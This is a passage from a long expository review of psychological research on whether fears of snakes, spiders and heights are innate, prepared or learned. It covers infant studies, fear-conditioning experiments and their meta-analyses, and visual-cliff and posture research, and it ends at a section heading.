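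Adults have heard a great deal about snakes, so babies make better subjects. In *Itsy Bitsy Spider*, Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017) measured the pupils of six-month-olds in Sweden. In constant light, wider pupils indicate increased activity in the brain's noradrenaline system, which is involved in alertness and stress.

The experimenters showed 16 babies pictures of spiders mixed with flowers, and of snakes mixed with fish. They matched each pair of pictures for colour, size and brightness, and gave the parents blacked-out glasses so that they could not react to the pictures. The babies' pupils widened by an average of 0.14 millimetres for spiders and 0.03 for flowers, but by 0.16 for both snakes and fish.

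Perhaps babies find any animal exciting, or perhaps the snakes had aroused them so much that they were still aroused when a fish appeared. To separate these explanations, Hoehl and colleagues ran a second study in which 16 babies saw only snakes and 16 saw only fish. The averages were now 0.29 for snakes and 0.17 for fish (p = 0.04). They concluded that six-month-olds are especially sensitive to snakes.

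The results don't fit the idea of lingering arousal very well. If snakes had made the fish more exciting in the first study, the response to fish should have dropped once the snakes were removed, but it hardly changed. Instead, the response to snakes nearly doubled. The fish may have reduced the response to snakes in the first study, or the second result may be partly chance, which is quite possible with 16 babies in each group. The evidence that babies respond more to snakes than to other animals is therefore weak.

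Even a solid difference in pupil size would not show that the babies were afraid, because pupils also widen when people concentrate. In one experiment that Hoehl and colleagues cite, seven-month-olds' pupils widened more for happy faces than for fearful ones. Other measures give little sign of fear. A frightened person usually startles more strongly, but babies aged six to nine months startled less during films of snakes than during films of elephants. Toddlers aged 18 to 36 months rarely back away from a live snake, even when they are free to do so.

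In adults, too, arousal and fear do not always match. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* (2026) reports that people's skin responses to pictures of heights matched how much fear they said they felt, but the link was much weaker for venomous snakes. People who scored high on a questionnaire about fear of snakes still had larger skin responses to them, so skin response has some use as a measure.

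A bias in attention best explains the babies' results. A baby that looks at snakes sooner and more alertly will be better placed to learn from a parent's scream, as the monkeys learned from the tapes. DeLoache and LoBue found some evidence of this, as babies associated films of moving snakes with frightened voices, but the effect did not appear with still pictures.

### The argument from strike speed

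Coelho and colleagues question whether fast detection would have saved anyone. They compared the speed of snakes with the speed of people.

| Event | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Strike of a saw-scaled viper | 69 milliseconds |
| Defensive strike of a lancehead, a South American viper | About 100 milliseconds |
| Strike of an Australian brown snake at an approaching person | 280 milliseconds |
| Pressing a key on seeing a picture of a snake | About 400 milliseconds |
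| Finding a snake in a grid of pictures | Nearly 1,000 milliseconds |

Most snakebites are to the legs, which react more slowly than the hands, so a person has almost no chance of dodging a strike once it has begun. Kangaroo rats, which rattlesnakes hunt, need to respond in about 60 milliseconds to escape. Evolution can evidently produce reactions suited to snakes, but people do not have them.

Snakes rarely strike from more than about 60 centimetres away, and they seldom chase people. In 455 close encounters with brown snakes, the snake advanced aggressively only three times. Coelho and colleagues conclude that detecting snakes quickly does not help, because at short range the strike is faster than detection and at long range there is no hurry.

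Strike speed counts against the idea that people evolved to dodge snakes, but not against the idea that they evolved to avoid stepping on them as they walk. Suppose a woman is walking at 1.4 metres per second towards a snake two metres ahead. She has one second to notice it and stop before she comes within 60 centimetres. Every tenth of a second she saves in noticing it leaves her 14 centimetres farther away. Supporters of the theory similarly argue that fast detection makes people freeze in mid-step.

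Snakebite records have a similar weakness, because they leave out the snakes that people saw in time. Many victims were asleep, working in thick vegetation or walking in the dark, and Coelho and colleagues take this to mean that a visual detector could not have helped them. But these are cases where detection failed, and the number of bites that good eyesight prevents is unknown.

A more serious difficulty is that people miss most snakes. On flat land with little vegetation, observers with over 20 years of experience missed more than three-quarters of the snakes above ground near them. Dyugmedzhiev (2026), in *An innovative approach to study human-snake interactions*, put dead vipers and model vipers on and beside tourist paths. Most tourists missed the ones on the paths, and almost none noticed those in the grass beside them.

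One reply is that snakes evolved such good camouflage because primates were so good at spotting them. That may be true, but it allows supporters to count both good and bad detection as evidence for the theory. A more informative test would be whether people find snakes more easily than equally well-hidden harmless animals. In a laboratory comparison of this kind in 2016, Nobuyuki Kawai and Hongshen He found that people recognised snakes more accurately than other animals in pictures that were hard to make out. Nobody seems to have made the comparison outdoors.

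Coelho and colleagues think evolution is more likely to have produced a response to broad features such as scales, sharp points or sudden approach, and that experience then narrows this response through selective habituation. They do not rule out an inherited response to snakes in particular, and mention that month-old white-faced capuchin monkeys give alarm calls at live snakes.

### Which snakes are frightening

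If people respond to features rather than to snakes as such, they should find some snakes more frightening than others, even among species that neither they nor their distant ancestors ever met. Frynta and colleagues tested this by asking 216 Somali and 167 Czech students to rank photographs of 32 species from most to least frightening. The species came from the Americas and Australia, continents that humans reached late.

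Somali and Czech students both ranked a South American rattlesnake as the most frightening snake. Pit vipers and big constrictors generally ranked high, and slender, mostly harmless snakes ranked low. The two groups' average rankings had a correlation of 0.81, although Somali students live among dangerous snakes and Czech students mostly don't. The width of a snake's body predicted fear best, with a correlation of 0.89 for the Somalis and 0.78 for the Czechs. None of the 15 measures of colour and pattern predicted fear.

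These correlations are between averages, which hide a lot of disagreement. Based on the agreement figures that Frynta and colleagues give, the rankings of two randomly chosen Somali students would have a correlation of only about 0.31, and those of two Czech students about 0.28. Many students must have been more afraid of some thin snakes than of some thick ones. The students also had to rank all the pictures, so the rankings show which snakes they feared more but not whether they feared any of them much.

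Thickness is not a very good guide to danger. Several of Australia's most venomous snakes are slender, and the students ranked them alongside harmless species. Death adders, which look like vipers but aren't, were the exception and ranked near the top. Frynta and colleagues suggest that judging by thickness still works well enough, because a thick snake is heavy and can produce more venom.

A snake's behaviour also affects how frightening it is. Cobras at rest are not especially frightening, even to Somalis, who share their country with them, but a cobra that spreads its hood can frighten people as much as a viper or more (*Hooding cobras can get ahead of other snakes*).

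Body shape may also explain an observation that Coelho and colleagues use to show the importance of experience. Campbell's monkeys in the Taï forest in West Africa called at Gaboon vipers, which live there, but not at black mambas, which nobody has reported there. Familiarity could explain the difference, but so could the students' rule, because Gaboon vipers are among the thickest snakes in Africa and black mambas are among the most slender.

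A larger study from the University of Aveiro, *From fascination to fear and disgust*, by Luiz Biondi and colleagues, appeared in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* on 30 September 2026. In October, Romeira (2026) reported in the Portuguese press article *O que nos faz ter medo de cobras?* that 377 people in Portugal and Brazil had judged pictures of 92 species of snake. Revista Amazônia's *Formato das cobras ajuda a explicar por que algumas provocam medo* (2026), which links to the paper, instead describes 92 images, some of which showed legless reptiles that are not snakes.

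In both countries, the responses fell into three groups. Vipers and some boas provoked fear, slender snakes mostly made a pleasant impression, and small burrowing snakes and several of the legless reptiles provoked disgust. So a long body without legs is not enough to frighten people. Participants could also find a snake both threatening and beautiful.

According to Romeira, the more frightening snakes tended to have triangular heads, thick bodies, ridged scales and densely patterned skin. This agrees with Frynta and colleagues' findings on thick bodies but not on patterns. Romeira's team used almost three times as many pictures, which would make a weak effect of pattern easier to detect.

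Triangles had already come up in *Revisiting the fear of snakes in children*, in which 635 children rated pictures as "nice" or "mean". They called snakes mean only when the pictures contained triangular shapes, and the same was true of pets and smiley faces. A child can call a picture mean without being afraid of it. But children see pets and smiley faces all the time, so neither a distrust of unfamiliar things nor a fear of snakes can explain why triangles made them seem mean.

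## Conditioning people to fear snakes and spiders in the laboratory

Experimenters give volunteers mild shocks while they look at pictures, and compare their responses to snakes and spiders with their responses to flowers, mushrooms or houses. They use this method because they cannot raise people without exposure to snakes, or frighten them as badly as the monkeys on Cook and Mineka's tapes were frightened. The psychologist Arne Öhman and his colleagues in Sweden began these experiments in the 1970s, and most later ones use a version of their design.

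### One shock or five

Öhman's group first had to deal with the fact that people sometimes sweated more at pictures of snakes than at other pictures before they had received any shocks. The threat of a shock sharply increased this difference. In this effect, called selective sensitization, a nervous person reacts more strongly to a snake without having learned anything about it.

Öhman and Mineka describe how an experiment from 1975 separated sensitization from learning. Volunteers saw pictures of either snakes or houses for eight seconds each. Some got a shock as the picture disappeared, some got shocks at other times, and some got none. The experimenters then stopped the shocks and showed the pictures ten more times. People who had been shocked straight after a snake picture kept sweating more than the comparison groups, even after only one shock. With houses, even five shocks did not produce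 a lasting response. Only the people who had learned to link snakes with shock said the picture frightened them more than before.

From 1976 the group mostly compared each person's responses to two similar pictures. Some volunteers might get a shock after every picture of a snake but never after one of a spider, while others might get a shock after every picture of a flower but never after one of a mushroom. The difference between a person's two responses measures learning, and the theory predicts a bigger difference for snakes and spiders than for flowers and mushrooms.

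In two of the experiments that the group published that year, the difference was bigger for snakes and spiders, but only after the shocks had stopped. While the shocks continued, all the participants learned so fast that there was little room for one group of them to do better. The results therefore supported Seligman's claim that prepared fears fade slowly, but not his claim that people learn them faster, which is how he defined preparedness.

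In 1978, Öhman's group tested whether snakes are simply more memorable than mushrooms, whatever they are paired with. They used the same pictures to warn volunteers that they would soon have to react to a signal as quickly as possible. This time, responses to the plants outlasted responses to the animals. The reversal resembles the one in Garcia and Koelling's rats, but it is less convincing because the volunteers had shown little sign of learning during the eight training trials. Öhman and Mineka reply that the later difference must come from something people learned during training.

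The type of punishment seems to matter too. In 1986, Edwin Cook and his colleagues found that learned responses to snakes and spiders lasted longer after shocks, or after a vibration combined with a noise, but not after a loud noise alone. They suggested that people readily link these animals with injury to the skin. They also found that heart rate rose when an animal signalled something unpleasant and fell when a plant or household object did. Heart rate is better evidence of fear than sweating, because a slowing heart usually indicates attention and a quickening one indicates defence.

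### The fear module

In 2001 Öhman and Mineka combined these results with the monkey experiments and research on the brain. They proposed that people and other mammals have a fear module, a fairly independent system that evolved to deal with threats to life. It has four features: selectivity, automaticity, encapsulation and a dedicated brain circuit. They compared these features to symptoms of a disease, because no single one is enough for a diagnosis but all four together make a strong case.

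Selectivity means that the module responds most readily to dangers that threatened our ancestors. Other cues can also come to activate it, through learning.

Automaticity means that the module can respond before a person knows what they have seen. To test this, Öhman and Joaquim Soares first trained people with clearly visible pictures, some of which were paired with a shock. They then showed each picture for 30 milliseconds and covered it with a scrambled one, so that viewers could only guess what it was. People still sweated more at a hidden snake or spider if it had been paired with shock, but hiding pictures of flowers and mushrooms abolished the learned response to them.

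In a later experiment, Öhman and Soares hid the snakes and spiders during training as well. People who had to name the hidden animal were right 50.5% of the time, no better than chance, but they still learned to sweat more at the animal that signalled shock. Another group, who had to rate how likely a shock was, gave slightly higher ratings after that animal. In a follow-up experiment, only people who were good at sensing their own heartbeat showed this difference. Öhman and Mineka conclude that these people were noticing their bodies' reactions. If they are right, a learned fear can shape conscious expectations as well as be shaped by them.

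Encapsulation means that conscious thought has little influence on the module once it is active. In a 1977 experiment, Kenneth Hugdahl and Öhman told volunteers that there would be no more shocks. Learned responses to circles and triangles stopped at once, but responses to snakes and spiders continued. The experimenters excluded people who said they doubted this assurance, but did not measure what the others expected. Later evidence has weakened the case for encapsulation. In *“Prepared” fear or socio-cultural learning?*, Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020) found that the same kind of instruction eliminated learned fear of snakes and spiders.

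The dedicated circuit centres on the amygdala. Rats lose a learned fear of a sound when researchers destroy part of the amygdala, but not when they destroy the part of the cortex that first processes sound. The amygdala is clearly important for fear, but as Öhman and Mineka acknowledge, this research used neutral cues, which have no special link with danger. A circuit that lets a rat learn to fear an arbitrary sound serves fear in general, so its existence is no evidence that the brain treats ancient dangers differently.

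### Ten experiments out of 32

The Swedish results soon gained a reputation for being hard to repeat. Öhman and Mineka thought most of the failed replications were unconvincing. In a well-known 1987 attempt by Harald Merckelbach and colleagues, the volunteers had barely learned to respond to either kind of picture, so there was little learning that could fade. Another experiment did not include anything unpleasant.

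In 2018 Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments with 1,887 participants. Only 10 of the experiments had found significantly slower extinction for snakes and spiders than for neutral pictures. By the usual convention, a result is significant if one at least as strong would occur less than one time in 20 without a real effect. Åhs and colleagues concluded that preparedness does not explain phobias, and suggested that the early successes might reflect publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones.

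In *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice (2020) objected that counting successes ignores statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect. If every experiment has 36% power, nearly two-thirds will miss a real effect.

Del Giudice also corrected the count. Cook's group had analysed six experiments together, so the 32 experiments provided only 27 tests. One of these lacked the crucial comparison. Another, by Anne Schell and colleagues, had found slower extinction, but Åhs and colleagues had counted it as a failure because the volunteers were briefly reminded of the shock beforehand. The corrected count is 11 successes in 26 tests.

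The dates of the significant results are more troubling than their total. In Del Giudice's table, all eight tests published by 1981 were significant, and all came from Öhman and his collaborators. Only three of the 18 tests published since then were significant. If each early test had a 36% chance of a significant result, all eight would be significant about three times in 10,000. Either the effect was much stronger in the early Swedish experiments, or some less successful tests went unreported.

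### Reading the p-values

Del Giudice used p-curve analysis to test whether selective reporting could explain all the successes. The method uses only significant results, so the number of missing failures doesn't affect it.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. When there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely, so significant results should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, with as many between 0.04 and 0.05 as below 0.01. When there is an effect, very small p-values become more common. When researchers try several analyses until one just passes, p-values tend to pile up slightly below 0.05.

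Of the 11 significant results, six had p-values below 0.01, compared with about two expected by chance alone. Only two were above 0.04. Del Giudice concluded that selective reporting alone could not explain the results. The analysis estimated the experiments' average power at 71%, but with so few results it could be anywhere from 39% to 90%. The estimate fell to 48% without the smallest p-value and to 31% without the two smallest. These lower figures fit better with a success rate of 11 in 26 (42%).

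The effect probably exists, but it is small. Del Giudice measured it with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's responses that an effect explains once other influences are set aside. The average was 0.035, or 3.5%, and it fell to 0.012, or 1.2%, without the experiments from Öhman's group. Both figures are rough because most of the papers that reported failures did not give enough detail to calculate an effect size, so Del Giudice filled these gaps with the average of the three that did.

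An experimenter would need between 100 and 230 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.012, depending on how strongly people's responses to the two pictures in a pair are correlated. The median experiment had 54 people, which gave it a 27% to 54% chance of detecting an effect that size.

The only test in the table with more than 230 people was the combined analysis of Cook's six experiments, which had 292 and an effect size of 0.001 (p = 0.27). Some of these volunteers heard a loud noise instead of feeling a shock, which may have weakened the effect. Öhman and Mineka treat the same data as support for their theory. Among volunteers who felt a shock or vibration, the chance of a skin response during extinction was 43% for animals that had signalled it and 36% for those that had not, a significant difference. For neutral pictures, the figures were 27% and 25%, and the difference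 was not significant. The theory predicts a larger difference for the animals than for the neutral pictures, but Öhman and Mineka do not report whether it was significantly larger.

Del Giudice thinks that preparedness may be too weak to explain how phobias start, but that it is too early to dismiss the theory. He recommends settling the question with one or more large preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data.

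### Slow to learn that a picture is safe

Stussi (2025), in *Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases*, analysed data from 247 people, more than Del Giudice's calculations call for. The data came from four experiments that Stussi and colleagues had already published, one of which is among Del Giudice's 11 successes, so this was not a new test. Unlike most earlier experiments, these included pleasant pictures that people care about.

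Each person saw two threatening pictures, two pleasant ones and two neutral ones. During training, one picture of each kind ended with a shock on five of its seven appearances, and the other never did. Each picture then appeared six more times without shocks. The threatening pictures were angry faces in three experiments and snakes in the fourth. The pleasant ones were baby faces, happy faces or erotic images, and the neutral ones were expressionless faces or coloured squares.

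Learned responses to threatening pictures faded more slowly than responses to neutral ones, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Responses to pleasant pictures faded just as slowly as responses to threatening ones. The data were about 20 times as probable if pleasant and threatening pictures have the same effect as if their effects differ.

To find out what people were learning on each trial, Stussi compared several mathematical models. The one that fitted best has separate rates for learning from harm and learning from its absence. Let *V* be how strongly a person expects a shock after a picture, from 0 to 1. After each appearance, *V* changes as follows:

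- If there is a shock, new *V* = *V* + *a* × (1 − *V*)
- If there is no shock, new *V* = *V* − *b* × *V*

The rate *a* determines how much a person learns from a shock, and *b* how much they learn from safety. With a single rate for both, people who quickly learned to fear a picture would also quickly stop fearing it once the shocks stopped. To produce Seligman's combination of fast learning and slow extinction, *a* must be high and *b* low.

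Stussi found no reliable difference in *a* between the kinds of picture. But compared with neutral pictures, *b* was about 0.07 lower for threatening pictures and about 0.05 lower for pleasant ones.

For example, suppose *a* is 0.4 for every picture, and *b* is 0.30 for a coloured square, 0.25 for an erotic image and 0.23 for a snake. These values are invented, but the differences between the values of *b* are Stussi's estimates. *V* starts at 0.5, as in Stussi's model, because volunteers know that some pictures will come with shocks. For every picture, the first shock raises *V* to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.70, and the second and last shock raises it to 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.82.

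| Picture | After two shocks | After one safe appearance | After two | After three | After six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Erotic image | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Snake | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

*V* falls below 0.1 after six safe appearances of the square and nine of the snake. The delay is noticeable, but far shorter than a phobia that lasts for decades. Avoiding snakes would prolong the fear, but that is true of any fear.

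Early in training, people's skin responses to the shocked and safe pictures diverged sooner for pleasant pictures than for neutral ones, which the model does not capture. The same may be true of threatening pictures, but the evidence was inconclusive. Stussi suggests that *a* may not reflect this early difference because the model estimates *a* over the whole of training, and because people sweat less at a picture the more they see it. Stussi also excluded 65 of the 312 volunteers, 26 of them because they had not learned to respond to any kind of picture, so the results apply to people who condition fairly readily.

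Other pooled data suggest that the difference lies in extinction. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* (Ney, Luck and colleagues, 2022) compared angry and neutral faces using data from 157 people. It found no difference in how fast people learned, but responses to angry faces faded more slowly.

### Is the mechanism specific to threats?

A module specialized for threats should not make people slow to learn that a baby is safe. Stussi argues that relevance to a person's needs, goals or values is what matters, and that snakes are just one example of relevant things.

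This is a problem for Öhman and Mineka's claim that fear learning is selective, but not for the broader idea that evolution shaped what people learn. Babies and sex matter a great deal to reproduction, so natural selection could have favoured lasting memories of anything that happens around them. The results don't support a general distrust of the unfamiliar either. The angry and expressionless faces all belonged to strangers, but people learned more quickly that the expressionless ones were safe.

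There are reasons to be cautious about the pleasant pictures. The evidence that they lower *b* is weak, although the evidence that sweating at them fades slowly is strong. In 1978 Öhman and Ulf Dimberg found lasting responses to angry faces but not to happy ones. Stussi also accepts that two mechanisms, one for threats and one for other things that matter, could happen to produce similar results. A picture of a snake isn't dangerous, so a mechanism that deals with real danger might hardly respond to it. Only about 40 of the 247 people saw snakes, so most of this evidence concerns faces.

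### Expecting the worst

The British psychologist Graham Davey proposed a simpler explanation of the Swedish results. He argued that people come to the laboratory already expecting something bad to follow snakes and spiders, and that this expectation produces the skin responses. According to *Preparedness and phobias* (Davey, 1995), the strength of the expectation depends on how dangerous people think the animal is, how afraid of it they already are, and how well it seems to fit the unpleasant event. Culture and personal experience influence all three.

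In experiments Davey published in 1992, people rated an unpleasant event, a vibration with a loud tone, as more likely after pictures of snakes and spiders than after neutral ones, even when he had told them it would not occur. Despite this expectation, they did not at first sweat more at the snakes and spiders, but they tended to do so after experiencing the event once.

Michael Dawson and colleagues had already found a close link between expecting a shock and sweating. They hid the pairings of pictures and shocks inside what looked like a memory test, so people took a while to notice them. Nobody sweated more at the picture paired with shocks than at the safe one until they had worked out which was which, whether the pictures showed animals or plants. During extinction, sweating and the expectation of a shock faded together, and both faded more slowly for snakes and spiders.

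A different kind of experiment shows how hard such expectations are to correct. In 1989 Andrew Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed people 72 slides of flowers, mushrooms and either snakes or spiders. Each slide was followed at random by a shock, a tone or nothing, so every kind of picture had a one in three chance of a shock. Afterwards, people who feared the animals greatly overestimated how often shocks had followed them, although they knew roughly how many animals and how many shocks there had been. This mistake is called an illusory correlation. People with little fear made a smaller error, which was not always statistically significant. When the experimenters replaced the tone with a chime and flashing lights that were as noticeable as the shock, people did not overestimate how often these followed the animals.

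Illusory correlations may also help to keep phobias going. Peter de Jong and colleagues found that people who still overestimated the link after treatment for spider phobia were more likely to have their fear return within two years.

Öhman and Mineka attribute these errors to the fear module. They point out that people also expect shocks after modern dangers such as damaged electrical sockets at first, but no longer overestimate the link by the end of the experiment. In their view, people feel afraid first and then adjust their beliefs to match.

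Their best evidence is the experiment by Schell and colleagues, who brought people back one or six months after training. Even after they had stopped expecting a shock, some of those who had trained with snakes or spiders kept sweating more at the animal that had signalled one. This is hard to explain if expectation causes the sweating. However, it happened only in people whose shocks had come half a second after the picture appeared, rather than eight seconds.

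Öhman and Mineka also argue that expectations are a product of evolution, so Davey's explanation is not an alternative to an evolutionary one. This is true, but if ordinary expectations can explain the results, there is less need for a separate module that is unaffected by expectations. Davey accepts that both mechanisms may exist.

In the two-rate model, a high starting expectation can't explain slow extinction unless experience is also slow to correct it. Suppose that people start with an expectation of 0.7 for snakes instead of 0.5. With the rates used above for the coloured square, five shocks and two safe appearances would shrink this difference from 0.2 to less than 0.01 before extinction began. Davey's theory does include the speed of correction, and Stussi's *b* is a way of measuring it. But Davey argues that some expectations resist correction because the cues seem dangerous, which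 doesn't fit babies, since hardly anyone expects an electric shock after seeing one.

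## Heights: caution that depends on learning to move

Researchers can study caution about heights without pictures. A sheet of strong glass over a drop looks dangerous but is safe to crawl on, so researchers can put babies at the edge and watch how they respond.

### The visual cliff

In 1960, the American psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described the visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a board across the middle. A patterned surface lies directly under the glass on the shallow side and several feet lower on the deep side.

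Gibson and Walk tested rats raised in darkness on the visual cliff, expecting them to wander onto both sides, but the rats kept to the shallow side. They then tested 36 babies, whose mothers tried to tempt them across. According to Feminist Voices' *Eleanor J Gibson*, a biographical profile, 27 babies left the board, and only three of them crawled onto the deep side.

Newborn goats and newly hatched chicks also avoid the deep side. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* notes, however, that rats relied on their whiskers as well as their eyes, and that kittens reared in the dark did not avoid the drop at first. In *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960), Gibson and Walk still concluded that every species they had tested seemed able to perceive and avoid a drop "as soon as they can move about".

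This is good evidence that the response is unlearned in chicks, which can take the test on the day they hatch. The evidence from babies is weaker because a baby has to crawl to take the test, and many of these babies had probably been crawling for weeks. Anything they had learned in that time would have looked innate.

### What crawling changes

Joseph Campos and his colleagues used a test that also works on babies who cannot crawl. They lowered each baby towards the glass and recorded whether its heart slowed, a sign of attention, or sped up, a sign of defence. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013), a review of this work, reports that babies' hearts slow over the deep side before they learn to crawl and speed up afterwards. The younger babies can see the drop but show no sign of minding it. At six months, they stretch out their arms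 to land on the shallow side but not on the deep side.

Mothers describe a similar change at home. New crawlers would crawl off a bed or the top of a staircase if nobody stopped them, but within two to four weeks they avoid the edge themselves.

Babies who can crawl tend to be older than those who can't, so the change could come from age. In *Specificity of Learning* (2000), the psychologist Karen Adolph describes a comparison that Campos and two colleagues made among babies who were all about eight months old. Of those who had been crawling for an average of 11 days, 35% avoided the deep side, compared with 65% of those who had been crawling for an average of 41 days.

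Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian (1992), in *Early Experience and Emotional Development*, found that babies who had moved around in wheeled walkers were wary of heights too. They also followed a baby with an orthopaedic disability, who showed no wariness while he could not move around by himself.

Parents decide who gets a wheeled walker, though, and they may give them to livelier babies. Audun Dahl and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing which babies, none of whom could crawl yet, would learn to drive a small powered cart by pulling a joystick. The experimenters then lowered each baby towards the deep side from a metre above it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reports that the drivers' hearts sped up, while the other babies' hearts did not speed up in the same way. This is strong evidence that moving around causes at least the bodily signs of wariness.

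Bad experiences don't seem to cause babies' caution around heights. Anderson and colleagues report that babies who have fallen more often are little or no more likely to avoid heights. Mothers' frightened faces are also an unlikely cause, because babies start using them as a guide only after this caution appears.

### How a drop could upset a baby's balance

Bennett Bertenthal and Campos proposed an explanation based on balance. When people move forward, the surfaces at the edges of their view stream backwards, and the brain uses this streaming to judge how the body is moving. Psychologists call this visual proprioception. It explains why a passenger on a stationary train can feel it move when the train on the next track pulls away. The proposed route from crawling to wariness has three steps:

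1. A baby in someone's arms may be looking in any direction as it moves, so the streaming tells it little about its own movement.
2. A crawling baby usually looks where it is going. The streaming now matches its movements, and it comes to rely on this for balance.
3. At the edge of a drop, the nearest visible surface is far away, so the streaming almost disappears. The baby's inner ears and muscles still register movement, but its eyes barely do. It feels unsteady and becomes wary.

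To measure visual proprioception, researchers sit a baby in a small room with side walls that slide back and forth, and record how much the baby sways with the walls. Dahl's group found that new crawlers who swayed more were more likely to avoid the deep side of the cliff. Driving the cart made babies sway more, and the drivers' hearts beat faster over the deep side only to the extent that they also swayed more.

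The random assignment shows that driving affects both swaying and heart rate, but not that one causes the other. To test the link more directly, researchers built a corridor on top of the glass, with either plain white walls or boldly patterned ones that restore some of the missing streaming. In early results, babies with more than six weeks of crawling experience were more likely to cross the deep side when the walls were patterned, as the theory predicts.

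Babies can become wary of heights without crawling. Among those who had neither crawled nor driven, the ones who swayed more tended to show more signs of wariness.

### The same edge in two postures

If crawling gives babies a fear of heights, they should have it whether they are sitting, crawling or standing. Adolph tested this without glass over the drop, and had an experimenter catch the babies who fell.

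Nineteen nine-month-olds reached for toys across a gap that was 76 centimetres deep and up to 90 centimetres wide. On average, they had been sitting for 104 days but crawling for only 45. Adolph measured the widest gap each baby could manage in each posture, which was about 27 centimetres when sitting and 10 when crawling, and compared gaps that were equally risky relative to those limits. The babies fell on 19% of risky trials when sitting and 61% when crawling. Six tried to crawl across every gap.

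The babies did not learn from falling, at least in the short run. When a crawling or sitting baby fell and then faced the same gap again, it went ahead on 88% of trials.

Adolph repeated the experiment with 17 other babies. Eight of them crawled into the 90-centimetre gap but avoided it when sitting. Across both experiments, at least 14 of 36 babies (39%) crawled into the widest gap. This is close to the 35% of babies with similar crawling experience who failed to avoid the glass cliff. Adolph and Campos disagree more about the reasons for crawling babies' behaviour than about the behaviour itself.

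Babies become reckless again when they start to walk. In an earlier study, Adolph followed babies as they learned to crawl and then walk down slopes. New crawlers plunged headfirst down steep slopes, but over several weeks they learned to slide down or stay put. As new walkers, the same babies walked over the edge of slopes they had recently avoided, and they learned no faster the second time. Some switched between caution and recklessness from one trial to the next, depending on whether they started on their hands and knees or on their feet.

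*Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific* (Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues, 2008) compared crawlers and new walkers, all 12 months old. The crawlers tried to crawl down a 50-degree slope on 2% of trials, and the walkers tried to walk down it on 58%. Even when their mothers urged them to stop, the walkers went ahead on 48% of trials.

New walkers are just as careless at a sheer drop. In *Decisions at the Brink*, Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) tested ten new walkers who could manage a step of only about 5 centimetres on average. They walked over a 90-centimetre edge on 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 30% when their mothers discouraged them. In The World's *Fear of heights seems pretty normal and even sensible* (2015), Adolph argues that if babies were simply afraid of heights, "you shouldn't see four different learning curves",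 one each for sitting, crawling, moving along furniture and walking.

Other experiments suggest that some caution does carry over. In 2005 David Witherington and colleagues found that new walkers avoided the glass cliff more consistently than crawlers of the same age. The babies in that study faced a drop of 130 centimetres with little encouragement, whereas babies in Adolph's early experiments had many trials, starting with easy ones, and adults cheered and offered toys. The glass can also hide mistakes. Karasik and colleagues point out that in one famous study, 11 of 17 babies who supposedly avoided the drop had first gone past the edge and then retreated.

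In *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour*, Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020) tested each baby once, in a climbing harness, at a real 75-centimetre drop. Among 58 crawlers, every extra month of moving around nearly doubled the odds of avoiding the drop. Among 44 walkers, avoidance was linked to how long they had crawled, but not to how long they had walked. Long practice at crawling therefore seems to help walkers, although they still have to relearn their limits.

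Burnay and colleagues also tested the babies at the edge of a tank filled with water to the level of the platform. The babies were about as likely to avoid the water as the drop, although the two edges look and feel very different. This is hard to explain if they were responding specifically to height.

### Avoiding an edge without fearing it

Adolph, Kretch and LoBue (2014), in *Fear of Heights in Infants?*, argue that there is no compelling evidence that babies fear heights. In their view, babies avoid a drop because they can see that they have no way down, much as an adult might walk around a pond without being afraid of it.

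Babies' facial expressions support this view. In the slope experiment, babies frowned or looked upset on only 5.9% of trials, rising to 15% on the steepest slope. The Psychologist reports that toddlers in another of Adolph's experiments responded to the chance of falling and not to how far they would fall, whereas a fear of heights should grow with the height.

Babies' cries fit this view less well. On slopes 10 degrees steeper than they could manage, crawlers whined or cried on 25% of trials, compared with 2% for new walkers. The crawlers, who recognised the danger, were therefore upset more often, although they were calm most of the time. A judgement about crawling also doesn't easily explain why a baby's heart speeds up when someone else lowers the baby. Most likely, babies avoid edges mainly because they judge what their bodies can do, and some are also frightened.

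### Childhood falls in Dunedin

Older children might learn caution from falling, even if babies don't. *Evidence for a non-associative model* (Poulton, Davies and colleagues, 1998) examined this with data from a study that has followed about 1,000 people from Dunedin, New Zealand, since birth. Parents reported their children's injuries at ages three, five, seven and nine, and the researchers checked hospital records where they could. They counted only falls that caused a fracture, dislocation, cut or head injury, and compared these with the fear of heights participants reported at 11 and 18.

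| Age at serious fall | Age when asked about fear | Afraid, among those who fell | Afraid, among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 11 | 2 of 49 (4.1%) | 50 of 703 (7.1%) |
| Under 5 | 18 | 4 of 55 (7.3%) | 95 of 820 (11.6%) |
| 5 to 9 | 11 | 4 of 54 (7.4%) | 48 of 713 (6.7%) |
| 5 to 9 | 18 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 102 of 789 (12.9%) |

If people learned to fear heights by falling, those who had fallen should be more afraid. Only one comparison was statistically significant, and it found less fear among those who had fallen. The numbers are small, but a strong effect of falling should still have shown up. If a serious fall between five and nine had doubled the risk of fear at 18, about 15 of the 60 children who had such a fall would have been afraid, instead of one.

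Bold children probably climb more and so fall more, which could explain why those who fell were less afraid. This also makes the study less conclusive, because if the children who fell were already less fearful than others, a fall could have made them somewhat more afraid without making them more afraid than other children.

### Fears that need no bad experience

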